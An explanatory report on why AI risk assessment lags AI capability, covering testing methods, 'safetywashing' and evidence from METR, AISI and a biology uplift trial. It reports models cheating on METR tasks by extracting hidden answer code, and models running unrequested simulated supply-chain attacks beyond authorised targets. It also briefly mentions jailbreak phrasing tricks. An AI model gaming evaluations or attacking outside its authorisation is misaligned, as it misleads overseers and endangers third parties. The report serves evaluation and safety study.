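# Why AI risk assessment trails AI capability, and when claims of responsible innovation become "washing"

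## What is AI risk assessment, and what does "washing" mean?

AI risk assessment means estimating what harm an AI system could cause, how severe that harm would be and how likely it is. The companies that build the most capable systems do much of this work themselves. When they release a new model, they often publish a report, in which they may state that the model passed its safety tests or that testers found no dangerous ability above a level the company had set beforehand. Regulators, customers and the public can rarely repeat the tests, so they have to decide how much to believe. Some critics accuse the companies of "washing", a term borrowed from greenwashing, which means presenting themselves as more responsible than their work justifies. Others respond that the companies are reporting honestly on a science that is still young.

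This section concerns general-purpose AI, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, defines as AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts. A model is the trained program, and a system is the model plus what a company builds around it, such as a chat window, content filters or a web search tool. The variety of tasks makes assessment difficult because a chatbot's developer cannot list everything people will do with it, whereas an insulin pump's maker can state what the pump is for. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) calls such systems "frontier AI" and notes that most AI risk management standards predate them and address narrower products.

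### Risk, and the five stages of managing it

"Risk" has two meanings in the standards that engineers and managers use. The general standard ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which takes in good surprises as well as bad ones. The safety guide ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it by the probability and the severity of harm to people, and that is the sense that matters here. In its simplest form the calculation is a product:

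risk = severity of harm × probability of harm

Older industries attach numbers to risk. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability at which a company commits to extra safeguards. But risk depends on more than capability. Two models with the same score on a biology test pose different risks if one is open to everyone and the other only to a few vetted laboratories.

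Risk management usually has five stages: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. A model that might help a novice make a biological weapon can illustrate each one.

During planning, the developer decides which products and users the assessment covers, including people who will misuse the model, and sets a criterion for acceptable risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an industry body, describes a typical criterion, under which a model without sufficient safeguards must not significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy such weapons.

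Identification means finding how harm could occur. Company staff and outside biologists do threat modelling, in which they write down how an attack might proceed, who would attempt it, and which steps amateurs usually fail at. They note the sources of risk (such as the model's knowledge of laboratory technique or its access to a search engine), the events that could follow, the existing controls, and the consequences if those controls fail. Ziosi and colleagues find that company frameworks focus on what a model can do and address the circumstances of its deployment less systematically.

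Most testing happens in the analysis stage, when the developer estimates how severe and how likely the harm is. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three approaches. A relative capability assessment compares the new model with an older one that the developer already considers safe, for instance by checking that the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks. A bottleneck assessment tests the model for a particular skill whose absence normally stops attackers, such as the ability to guide a beginner through laboratory work. In a threat simulation, people carry out a harmless imitation of a large part of the attack, with and without the model. Comparison with an older model usually requires the fewest resources, but if a company measures each model only against the previous one, absolute risk can climb while every comparison looks acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues call this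 a "boiling frog" dynamic.

In the next step, risk evaluation, the developer compares the estimated risk with the criterion set during planning and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The term is confusing because in AI an "evaluation" nearly always means a test of a model. A company's "evaluations" therefore provide the risk analysis, and someone still has to decide what the results mean for a release.

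Mitigation means reducing the risk until it meets the criterion. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its answers or restrict who may use it. The developer then has to judge the remaining risk, called the residual risk. If it is still too high, the developer can either add more safeguards or not release the model.

Standards divide this process differently. Bengio and colleagues count four components. They merge analysis and evaluation, and they include governance, the oversight of the whole process, instead of planning. Strictly, "risk assessment" covers identification, analysis and evaluation, but people in AI often use it loosely to mean only the tests.

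### The main tools

Benchmarks are standardised sets of scored tasks that developers can run quickly to compare models over time. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, for example, has questions on knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that may interest malicious actors. The score is a proxy for dangerous knowledge and does not show that anybody could act on it. Once most models score near the top, a benchmark no longer distinguishes between them.

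In red-teaming, a term borrowed from military and security exercises, people or automated systems act as adversaries and search for ways to make an AI system fail or cause harm. Unlike a fixed benchmark, red-teamers can adapt their attacks to the system they are testing. But the results depend heavily on who takes part, how much access they have and how many attempts they make. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find a risk does not imply that the risk is low.

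A human uplift study measures how much a model helps people do a task. Researchers give one group access to the model, withhold it from another, and compare the results. Suppose 10 of 50 novices complete a laboratory task with the model and 5 of 50 complete it without. The success rate doubles from 10% to 20%, an uplift of ten percentage points. With groups this small, chance alone could plausibly produce such a difference, so a useful study may need many more participants.

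Tests also differ in what they measure. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* distinguishes dangerous capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, from alignment evaluations, which test how inclined it is to use its abilities for harm. A model may be able to write working attack code but rarely do so unasked. Safeguard tests check whether protections hold when somebody tries to get around them. A typical attempt is a "jailbreak", a prompt that leads a model to answer a request it would normally refuse.

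All of these results depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, extra training or computing power. A model that fails a task on its first attempt may succeed within a hundred attempts, or with better tools. A low score can reflect either a weak model or weak elicitation, and readers need to know how hard the testers tried to tell which.

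Other tools organise the evidence or check it. An audit is a formal examination of a system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, by an internal team or an outside party. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. It is useful because it exposes the reasoning, so a critic can accept the test results and still dispute that they show the system is safe. People in the field call such methods assurance. *The case for a broader approach to AI assurance* (Thomas, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) uses the word as an umbrella term for impact assessments, audits, certification and other procedures that provide evidence that an AI system is legal, ethical and technically robust.

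The public mostly learns about AI risk assessment through two kinds of document. A system card describes a particular model's abilities, tests, safeguards and limits. A safety framework sets out in advance how a company will identify and manage severe risks, usually with capability thresholds and the measures that each threshold triggers. A company's system cards should contain evidence that it kept the commitments in its framework. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

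### Responsible innovation

Responsible innovation is a broader idea than safety testing, and it took shape in European research policy, not in AI. An influential definition comes from *A vision of Responsible Research and Innovation* (2013) by René von Schomberg, a European Commission official. It describes a transparent, interactive process in which innovators and the rest of society "become mutually responsive to each other", so that the innovation and its products are ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable. Von Schomberg starts from a gap in ordinary regulation. The state requires companies to show that a product works, meets quality standards and is safe, but nobody has a formal duty to show that a technology does any good, because that question is left to the market.

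One of von Schomberg's examples is the Dutch electronic patient record. The project cost 300 million euros over 15 years, and the government abandoned it in 2011 after the senate voted it down over privacy. The developers had let technology drive the work and addressed privacy only late. Von Schomberg argues that irresponsible outcomes seldom come from a single irresponsible actor, and that more often the people involved were unaware of the social setting or could not resolve their conflicts.

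Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten gave the idea a more practical form in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013). Their framework has four dimensions. Anticipation is thinking through what could happen, and reflexivity is examining one's own assumptions and motives. Inclusion brings in the public and the people a technology affects. Responsiveness means changing course based on what the other three reveal. It gives an outsider the most to check, because it requires a change in the project.

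Safety tests cover only part of responsible innovation. Von Schomberg includes continuing risk assessment in his scheme, but a developer could run every test described above without consulting anyone outside the company. He also concedes that the concept has no agreed definition, which makes claims of responsible innovation easy to make and hard to dispute.

### Greenwashing and the words that came after it

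Greenwashing means making a company or product look better for the environment than it is. Writers usually credit the American environmentalist Jay Westerveld with coining the word. In 1986 he criticised hotels for asking guests to reuse towels for the planet's sake, because he thought the hotels mainly wanted to save money.

"Ethics washing" applies the same charge to technology companies and governments that offer ethical principles, advisory boards or guidelines in place of binding rules or real changes. No single person clearly coined the term. Ben Wagner discussed it in a 2018 essay on ethics as an escape from regulation, and in 2019 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger criticised the European Union's AI ethics guidelines, which he had helped to draft, as ethics washing.

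"Responsibility washing" applies the same idea to responsible innovation. Health technology researchers writing in The Conversation define it as creating an impression of responsible innovation without discernible efforts on matters such as health equity, affordability and sustainability. They credit management scholars with warning about it nearly a decade earlier. They say it can happen "whether intentionally or not", because the field lacks a standard definition and clear criteria for assessment. An AI company, too, may sincerely believe a claim that its tests do not support.

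"Audit-washing" means using an inadequate audit to claim compliance or safety. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu brought the term into the debate on AI in a 2022 paper for the German Marshall Fund, a policy institute. Even an honest audit can be inadequate if its scope is too narrow for the label it supports. According to Thomas and colleagues, for example, most AI assurance assesses harm to individuals at the point of use, so a system could earn the label "ethical" while exploitative labour and mining further up its supply chain go unexamined.

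"Safetywashing" has had several meanings in a few years. Scholl's LessWrong post *Safetywashing* (2022) proposed the word for people and companies that misleadingly present their work as more helpful to AI safety than it is. Scholl did not claim to have found deception in every case, and a reader replied that people in AI ethics had already used the word in 2018. *Safetywashing*, by Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), applied it to measurement, where researchers can present a gain in general capability as progress on safety. A 2026 paper, *Safety Washing*, uses the two-word form for current evaluation methods' systematic overestimation of model safety, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. Ren and colleagues' meaning is the most useful because researchers can test for it by checking whether safety scores rise with general capability.

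### Tests that come too late and tests that do not predict

Complaints about AI testing often treat two separate problems as one. The assessment lag is the time by which assessment methods trail the systems they are meant to assess. The evaluation gap is the failure of pre-release test results to predict how useful or risky a system will be in real use. Bengio and colleagues treat this gap as one of the main limits on current assessments.

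Suppose a company releases a model in March, and the results of an uplift study on biological weapons come out in September. The lag is this six-month delay. Even if the study is excellent, the company may already be selling a more capable model by the time the results come out. There can also be an evaluation gap, where results are available on time but are weak evidence for the decision to release. For example, the model might score low on a multiple-choice biology benchmark on the day of release, but that score is weak evidence if it has little to do with how well the model helps somebody at a laboratory bench.

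The lag and the gap also have different remedies. More staff and earlier access to models can shorten the lag, but they don't by themselves fix a test that measures the wrong thing. More realistic tests can narrow the gap, but Ziosi and colleagues note that these are often slow and expensive, especially when they need many qualified participants. Developers may therefore have to wait longer for better predictions, and those in a hurry will tend to rely on benchmarks instead.

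Neither problem amounts to washing on its own. A company that writes "the model scored low on this benchmark, and our uplift study is still running" has told readers the limits of its evidence. If it writes that the model cannot help anyone build a weapon, based on the same evidence, it is claiming more than its tests show, whatever its intent.

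## How far does risk assessment trail the capabilities it is meant to assess?

The assessment lag has no single agreed measure. Researchers can observe parts of it, such as how many months a difficult test stays difficult, how long testers need to replace a test that has become too easy, and how old the models in published studies are. The observations that translate into calendar time suggest delays of a few months to about a year, but they measure different things and cannot be added into one figure. Some tests seem to be keeping up.

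### Why a saturated test cannot rule out a danger

A test is saturated when the best models pass nearly all of it. Saturation matters for risk because developers often rule out a danger by testing the model on tasks that need less skill than a real attack would. If the model fails those tasks, they conclude that it probably could not carry out the attack either.

If a test consists of 40 hacking exercises, all easier than taking over a company's network, a model that solves only 6 almost certainly can't take over the network, provided the testers tried hard to bring out its full ability. A model that solves 39 might be able to do it, or might still be far from it.

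Saturation removes one argument that a model is safe, but it doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. The developer then needs other evidence of safety or has to act as if the danger might be real.

### How long hard benchmarks lasted

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had replaced the original problems with a corrected set of 43 in June 2026, but the corrections probably explain only part of such a large rise.

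ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether a model can work out how to solve unfamiliar interactive puzzles. People can solve all of them. The best model scored no more than 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that in September Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The choice of harness therefore determines whether models nearly exhausted the benchmark in six months or it can still measure progress. The foundation uses the lower score to compare Astra with other models.

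Both benchmarks show that experts who set out to write very hard tests can be wrong about how long the tests will stay hard, though neither measures danger directly. Tests of hacking skill, which are closer to a real risk, have had the same problem. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) describes older cyber benchmarks as narrow puzzles that recent models solve easily, and quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that evaluations "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". It also cites the co-founder of a security firm, who said the firm's agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. He sells AI hacking services, so this claim needs independent confirmation.

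### METR's time horizon and its ceiling

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to avoid the limits of ordinary benchmark scores by measuring ability in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works alone for two hours.

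METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes an average (the geometric mean) of the successful times. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The curve has this form, where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

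probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

A model with a two-hour horizon and a β of 1 would have an 80% chance of succeeding at a half-hour task, a 50% chance at a two-hour task and a 25% chance at a six-hour task.

The method works well while the tasks extend far enough beyond the model's horizon that it fails many of them. Suppose instead that the longest tasks take 16 hours and the model passes 80% of those. With β still at 1, the formula gives a horizon of 64 hours, or 144 hours if the model passes 90%. If there were only ten tasks of that length, one extra success would raise the estimate from 64 to 144 hours.

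METR ran into this problem quickly. Most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). A revised set, Time Horizon 1.1, added longer tasks and dropped some flawed ones. Growth in time horizons was about tenfold a year on that set, according to *METR Time Horizons*. METR's earlier estimate of a doubling every seven months amounts to a little over threefold a year. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

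In November 2025 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The estimate fit the existing trend, so METR could still judge the model a low-risk improvement on earlier models for two dangers: the automation of AI research, and models that copy themselves and operate outside human control.

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and could not get a usable figure. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with these attempts:

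| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest figure is nearly seven working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The lowest is about the same as the older Claude Opus 4.6's. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave such a wide interval because METR had few long tasks to begin with, and was then left with no data at all for several of the most informative ones.

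METR called none of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends on OpenAI's own figures and on the assumption that the trend had held, and METR could no longer check either with its independent test.

An outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026, on LessWrong), tested how uncertainty in METR's human times would affect its results. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The speed of progress is therefore better established than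 the level a model has reached, but developers need the level to decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

METR replaced its chart on 20 November 2026, about six and a half months after the warning notice. In the update's title, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state that abilities relevant to AI research "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new set includes more open-ended work and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones. Models did worse on work that needed judgement. For example, when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The chart's replacement is probably the clearest example of an assessment lag with a start and end date, though six and a half months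 is the time one organisation needed to extend one test.

Another set of tests is also becoming too easy to measure new models well. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* examines how long a task a model can do without writing out its reasoning. This matters for safety because developers read that reasoning to catch misbehaviour. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks in the set, up from 4 for the earlier GPT-5.5. The testers could only roughly estimate its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, at between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably around 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, they had expected horizons to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

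Even an up-to-date public chart covers only some models, and the public knows least about the newest ones. In August 2026 METR's page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as models without a published horizon. A measurement usually takes METR at least one or two weeks, and it doesn't have the staff to cover every release. Companies also use models internally that outsiders can't test. METR spent 11 weeks studying how AI speeds up research at Anthropic, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026) reports that the models behind the acceleration were unreleased. Scores on Anthropic's version of a combined capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found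 most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

### British government tests of hacking ability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models, sometimes before release. Its cyber tests include separate tasks and simulated computer networks, known as ranges, where a model has to chain many steps together. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI found that recent models did better on its cyber tasks than the trend since 2024 had predicted. It also calculated a doubling time of about four months for the stricter version of METR's time horizon, which requires an 80% success rate.

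In a later AISI simulation, results were still far below the maximum. In late September, The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that a pre-release version of Astra had completed a supply-chain attack nobody asked for in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other organisations rely on, and here the targets were outside the limits of the assignment. The attacks were simulated and OpenAI's cyber filters were off, so the figures don't predict how often the public product would attack anyone. They do show that a complex simulation can still separate two models after simple puzzles have stopped doing so.

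OpenAI's own test gave the opposite ranking. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time on difficult or impossible tasks, and Astra never did. The two tests differ in tasks and conditions, so both results may be correct, but a reader who saw only one would think the question more settled than it is.

### The "Frontier Lag" audit of academic research

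Much of what doctors, lawyers and officials know about AI comes from academic papers, many of which test models that better ones have already overtaken. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026; first version May, revised September) measures the gap between them.

The researchers collected 112,303 records of papers from 2022 to early 2026 that matched keywords such as "ChatGPT", and kept 18,574 that tested a named language model on work in medicine, law, coding, education or science. They used a language model to extract the details from titles and abstracts. For each paper, they compared the strongest model tested with the strongest one publicly available at the time of the test. They measured strength on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and sets GPT-5 at 150.

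The median gap was 10.45 points, and it was growing by about 4 points a year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart, differ by 7.9 points, so at that rate 10.45 points is about a year of progress. The conversion is rough because some of the gap comes from researchers choosing a cheaper model when the same company already offered a stronger one.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full text gave the date of their tests, and the researchers had to estimate the others. If they dated a test too late, they compared its model with rivals that did not exist when the test was run, which made the gap look too large. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points, or about four months at the same rate. A check of related records also suggested that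 the keyword search had found only about 60% of the papers that qualified.

Testing old models would be less of a problem if papers stated clearly what was tested. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Some models have a reasoning mode, which lets them work through a problem before answering. Among papers on these models, only 21.2% of full texts stated whether the mode was on. A study of a cheap model with reasoning switched off can then lead to headlines about what AI can't do.

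Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the studies with newer models, so they can't tell how many conclusions would change. They also don't accuse anyone of bad faith. Their audit covers research on how well AI does professional work, so it is good evidence that the published literature lags behind AI capability, but only indirect evidence about the safety tests developers use to decide whether to release a model.

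### Evidence that tests are keeping up

Indices that combine several benchmarks can still rank models after scores on individual benchmarks have neared the maximum, because index makers can add harder tests and drop old ones. But they may not separate the leading models. In November 2026, Zvi reported in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the leading models were tied at 62 on the index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 came out ahead only at its most expensive setting. A ranking can't establish whether the top model is safe. It helps assess risk mainly when a new model scores no higher than one whose dangers testers already understand.

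Real work remains much harder for models than most benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for agents on the company's own research tasks. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Results also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run the models. These rates are low enough that the measure can still show substantial progress.

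Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such figures to argue that METR's chart, and forecasts built on it, greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, whereas real projects are messy. If he is right, a benchmark may be saturated partly because it is easy, and the danger may be further off than the score suggests. METR accepts much of this and warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's work. The argument is more reassuring about the automation of a whole research programme, which requires reliability on messy work, than about an attacker who can tolerate a low success rate because he can try a hundred times and needs to succeed only once.

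A test that can no longer rule out a danger can still serve as a warning. In August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the highest cyber risk level in its safety framework, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). The company paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, and in September it placed Astra at that level. OpenAI did not need a precise measurement to take precautions. But such a test only works as a warning if the company treats uncertainty as a reason to act, and it cannot show how much protection is enough.

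### Why the lag has no common scale

We can't measure the lag in units of capability, because AI capability has no unit. The post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares benchmark scores with temperature. One degree Celsius is always the same amount of extra heat, but one more point on a benchmark can reflect a tiny improvement or a huge one. Scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much, so they can't show how far a test has fallen behind.

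The time horizon has a real unit, hours of human work, but an hour of human work isn't a fixed amount of difficulty for a machine. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

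The available measurements also come mostly from a few subjects. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Developers can train models more easily on such tasks, and testers can score the answers more cheaply. Progress may be slower where answers are hard to check, but researchers have fewer measurements of it there.

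## Why does assessment fall behind?

Risk assessment falls behind for several reasons, and more money would remove only some of them. Testers can't list every use of a general-purpose model, and the model can gain abilities after testing ends. Their most informative tests depend on people, which limits how fast the tests can be done. Testers also tend to have less time, access and money than developers, and they have no theory for predicting what a new model will be able to do.

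### More uses than any test can cover

Suppose a tester wants to check how a model handles 50 dangerous topics in 20 languages, with 10 kinds of user and 10 sets of tools. Testing every combination just once would take 100,000 questions.

How a request is worded can also affect whether a model's safety training holds. Bengio and colleagues report that users could get past some models' safety training by phrasing a harmful request in the past tense or writing it in a language that was rare in the training data. A user can also work up to a request over a long conversation. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in November 2026 that tests with a single prompt may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations. In December, OpenAI acknowledged more broadly that it wants to know how its models behave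 "across far more situations than we can ever test", in a post quoted in RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026).

Testers can get a fair estimate of how often ordinary users will run into a failure by trying a random sample instead of everything. A random sample is much less useful against an attacker, who looks for the rare combination it missed.

### Abilities that arrive after the test

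A test result applies to a model in a particular set-up, and the set-up can change the day after release. Bengio and colleagues find that gains in ability increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training. Developers refine the model for specific tasks or let it use more computing power while it works on an answer. Customers can also add their own tools. Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, for example, came from the same model with different supporting software.

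More computing power can also allow more attempts at a task. If a model succeeds 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, a tester who runs it five times has a 41% chance of seeing a success. A user who runs it twenty times has an 88% chance, provided he can recognise a successful attempt. Testers can allow for this by using more computing power than they expect users to use, but they have to guess how cheap computing will become and which tools people will build.

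Changes made after testing can also do harm without making a model more capable. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

### What a longer test would cost

METR's time horizons show how expensive it is to stay ahead of the models, because testers have to time people on long tasks. Suppose that time horizons double every four months and a new set of tasks takes a year to build. The horizon will double three times during that year, so the hardest tasks have to be eight times as long as today's horizon:

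length of hardest tasks = today's horizon × 2^(building time / doubling time)

Starting from the 16-hour horizon at which METR's old tasks became unreliable, this gives 128 hours, or more than three working weeks, for a single task. If the set has 50 such tasks and three people attempt each one, the attempts take 50 × 3 × 128 = 19,200 hours, more than ten people would work full-time in a year.

The starting point has since moved. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models can finish tasks of about a working week, and that the length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The cost depends heavily on these numbers:

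| Horizon at the start | Doubling time | Time to build | Hardest tasks | Human work for 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 4 months | 6 months | 45 hours | about 6,800 hours |
| 16 hours | 4 months | 12 months | 128 hours | 19,200 hours |
| 40 hours | 4 months | 12 months | 320 hours | 48,000 hours |
| 40 hours | 3.6 months | 12 months | 403 hours | about 60,500 hours |

An eightfold rise in a year is plausible. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher released in January, quoted a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A 40-hour working week is about eight times that, although METR used different tasks for the two figures.

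These costs are minimums. A model on the trend line would already pass half of the hardest tasks on the day the new set is ready, so the testers would have to start on the next set almost at once. Failed human attempts also raise the cost. If half of the attempts failed after the full 128 hours, the testers would have to pay for 38,400 hours to get three usable completion times for each task.

Testers can save time by hiring more people. If 150 qualified people worked at the same time, they could finish the 128-hour tasks in a little over three weeks, but a tester may struggle to find that many who are available. Estimating how long a task would take is cheaper, and METR does this for some of its tasks. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in the human times, the confidence intervals for models' horizons widened by 14%. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had stronger people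 attempt the harder tasks, which would be a more serious problem because it could distort the doubling time.

### A trial that took longer than a model generation

Trials in which people attempt dangerous work, or a harmless imitation of it, are slower still. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether language models help novices in a biology laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund it. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet with AI tools blocked.

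From 26 June to 22 August 2025, both groups worked on five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to choose, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The language models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

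The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with the models greatly reducing success or more than doubling it, so it doesn't show that they were useless.

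Other results point to a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The researchers then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

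The trial was too small because the work proved harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the usual formula, they would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. Even at its actual size, the trial would have taken nearly 24,000 hours of participants' time if everybody had come to every session.

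The models kept changing during and after the trial. Participants began with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and other models of that generation, and gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August, well into the trial. Hong and colleagues published on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session. By then, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had come out. The researchers also mention Biomni Lab, a newer system specialised in biology that makes fewer of the errors that held participants back. They warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced AI could do.

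The trial was still useful because it showed something a benchmark could not. Models of that generation did very well on biology benchmarks, and the trial gave good reason to doubt that those scores translate into large gains for a beginner in the lab. But it measured the help available from models in mid-2025, and a company deciding whether to release a model in 2026 needs to know about that model.

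### Release dates, access and money

Developers set their own release dates, and Bengio and colleagues note that a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Three weeks of final testing is enough for METR to measure a time horizon, but too short for an eight-week laboratory trial. According to Business Standard, companies are responding by testing throughout development, which gives them more time. This helps most when an early version resembles the finished model.

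The time between models may also be shrinking. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez discusses METR's investigation of research at Anthropic and the prospect of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build ever better successors. She argues that each faster round leaves less time to check a model before it helps build the next one. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but outsiders can't check that share because of redactions.

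Outside testers usually start later than the company's own staff, if they can start at all. An outsider limited to public models would have missed the three stronger internal models that METR's investigation covered. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that company policy determines what access groups such as METR get in the United States, though Anthropic has promised six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Governments have more authority but often need companies' consent as well. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an opinion piece on the OECD's AI policy site, counts 11 jurisdictions with AI safety institutes or similar bodies and describes the American government's testing agreements with five large developers as voluntary. Companies have legitimate reasons for some secrecy, including the security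 of their models, but it still slows outsiders down.

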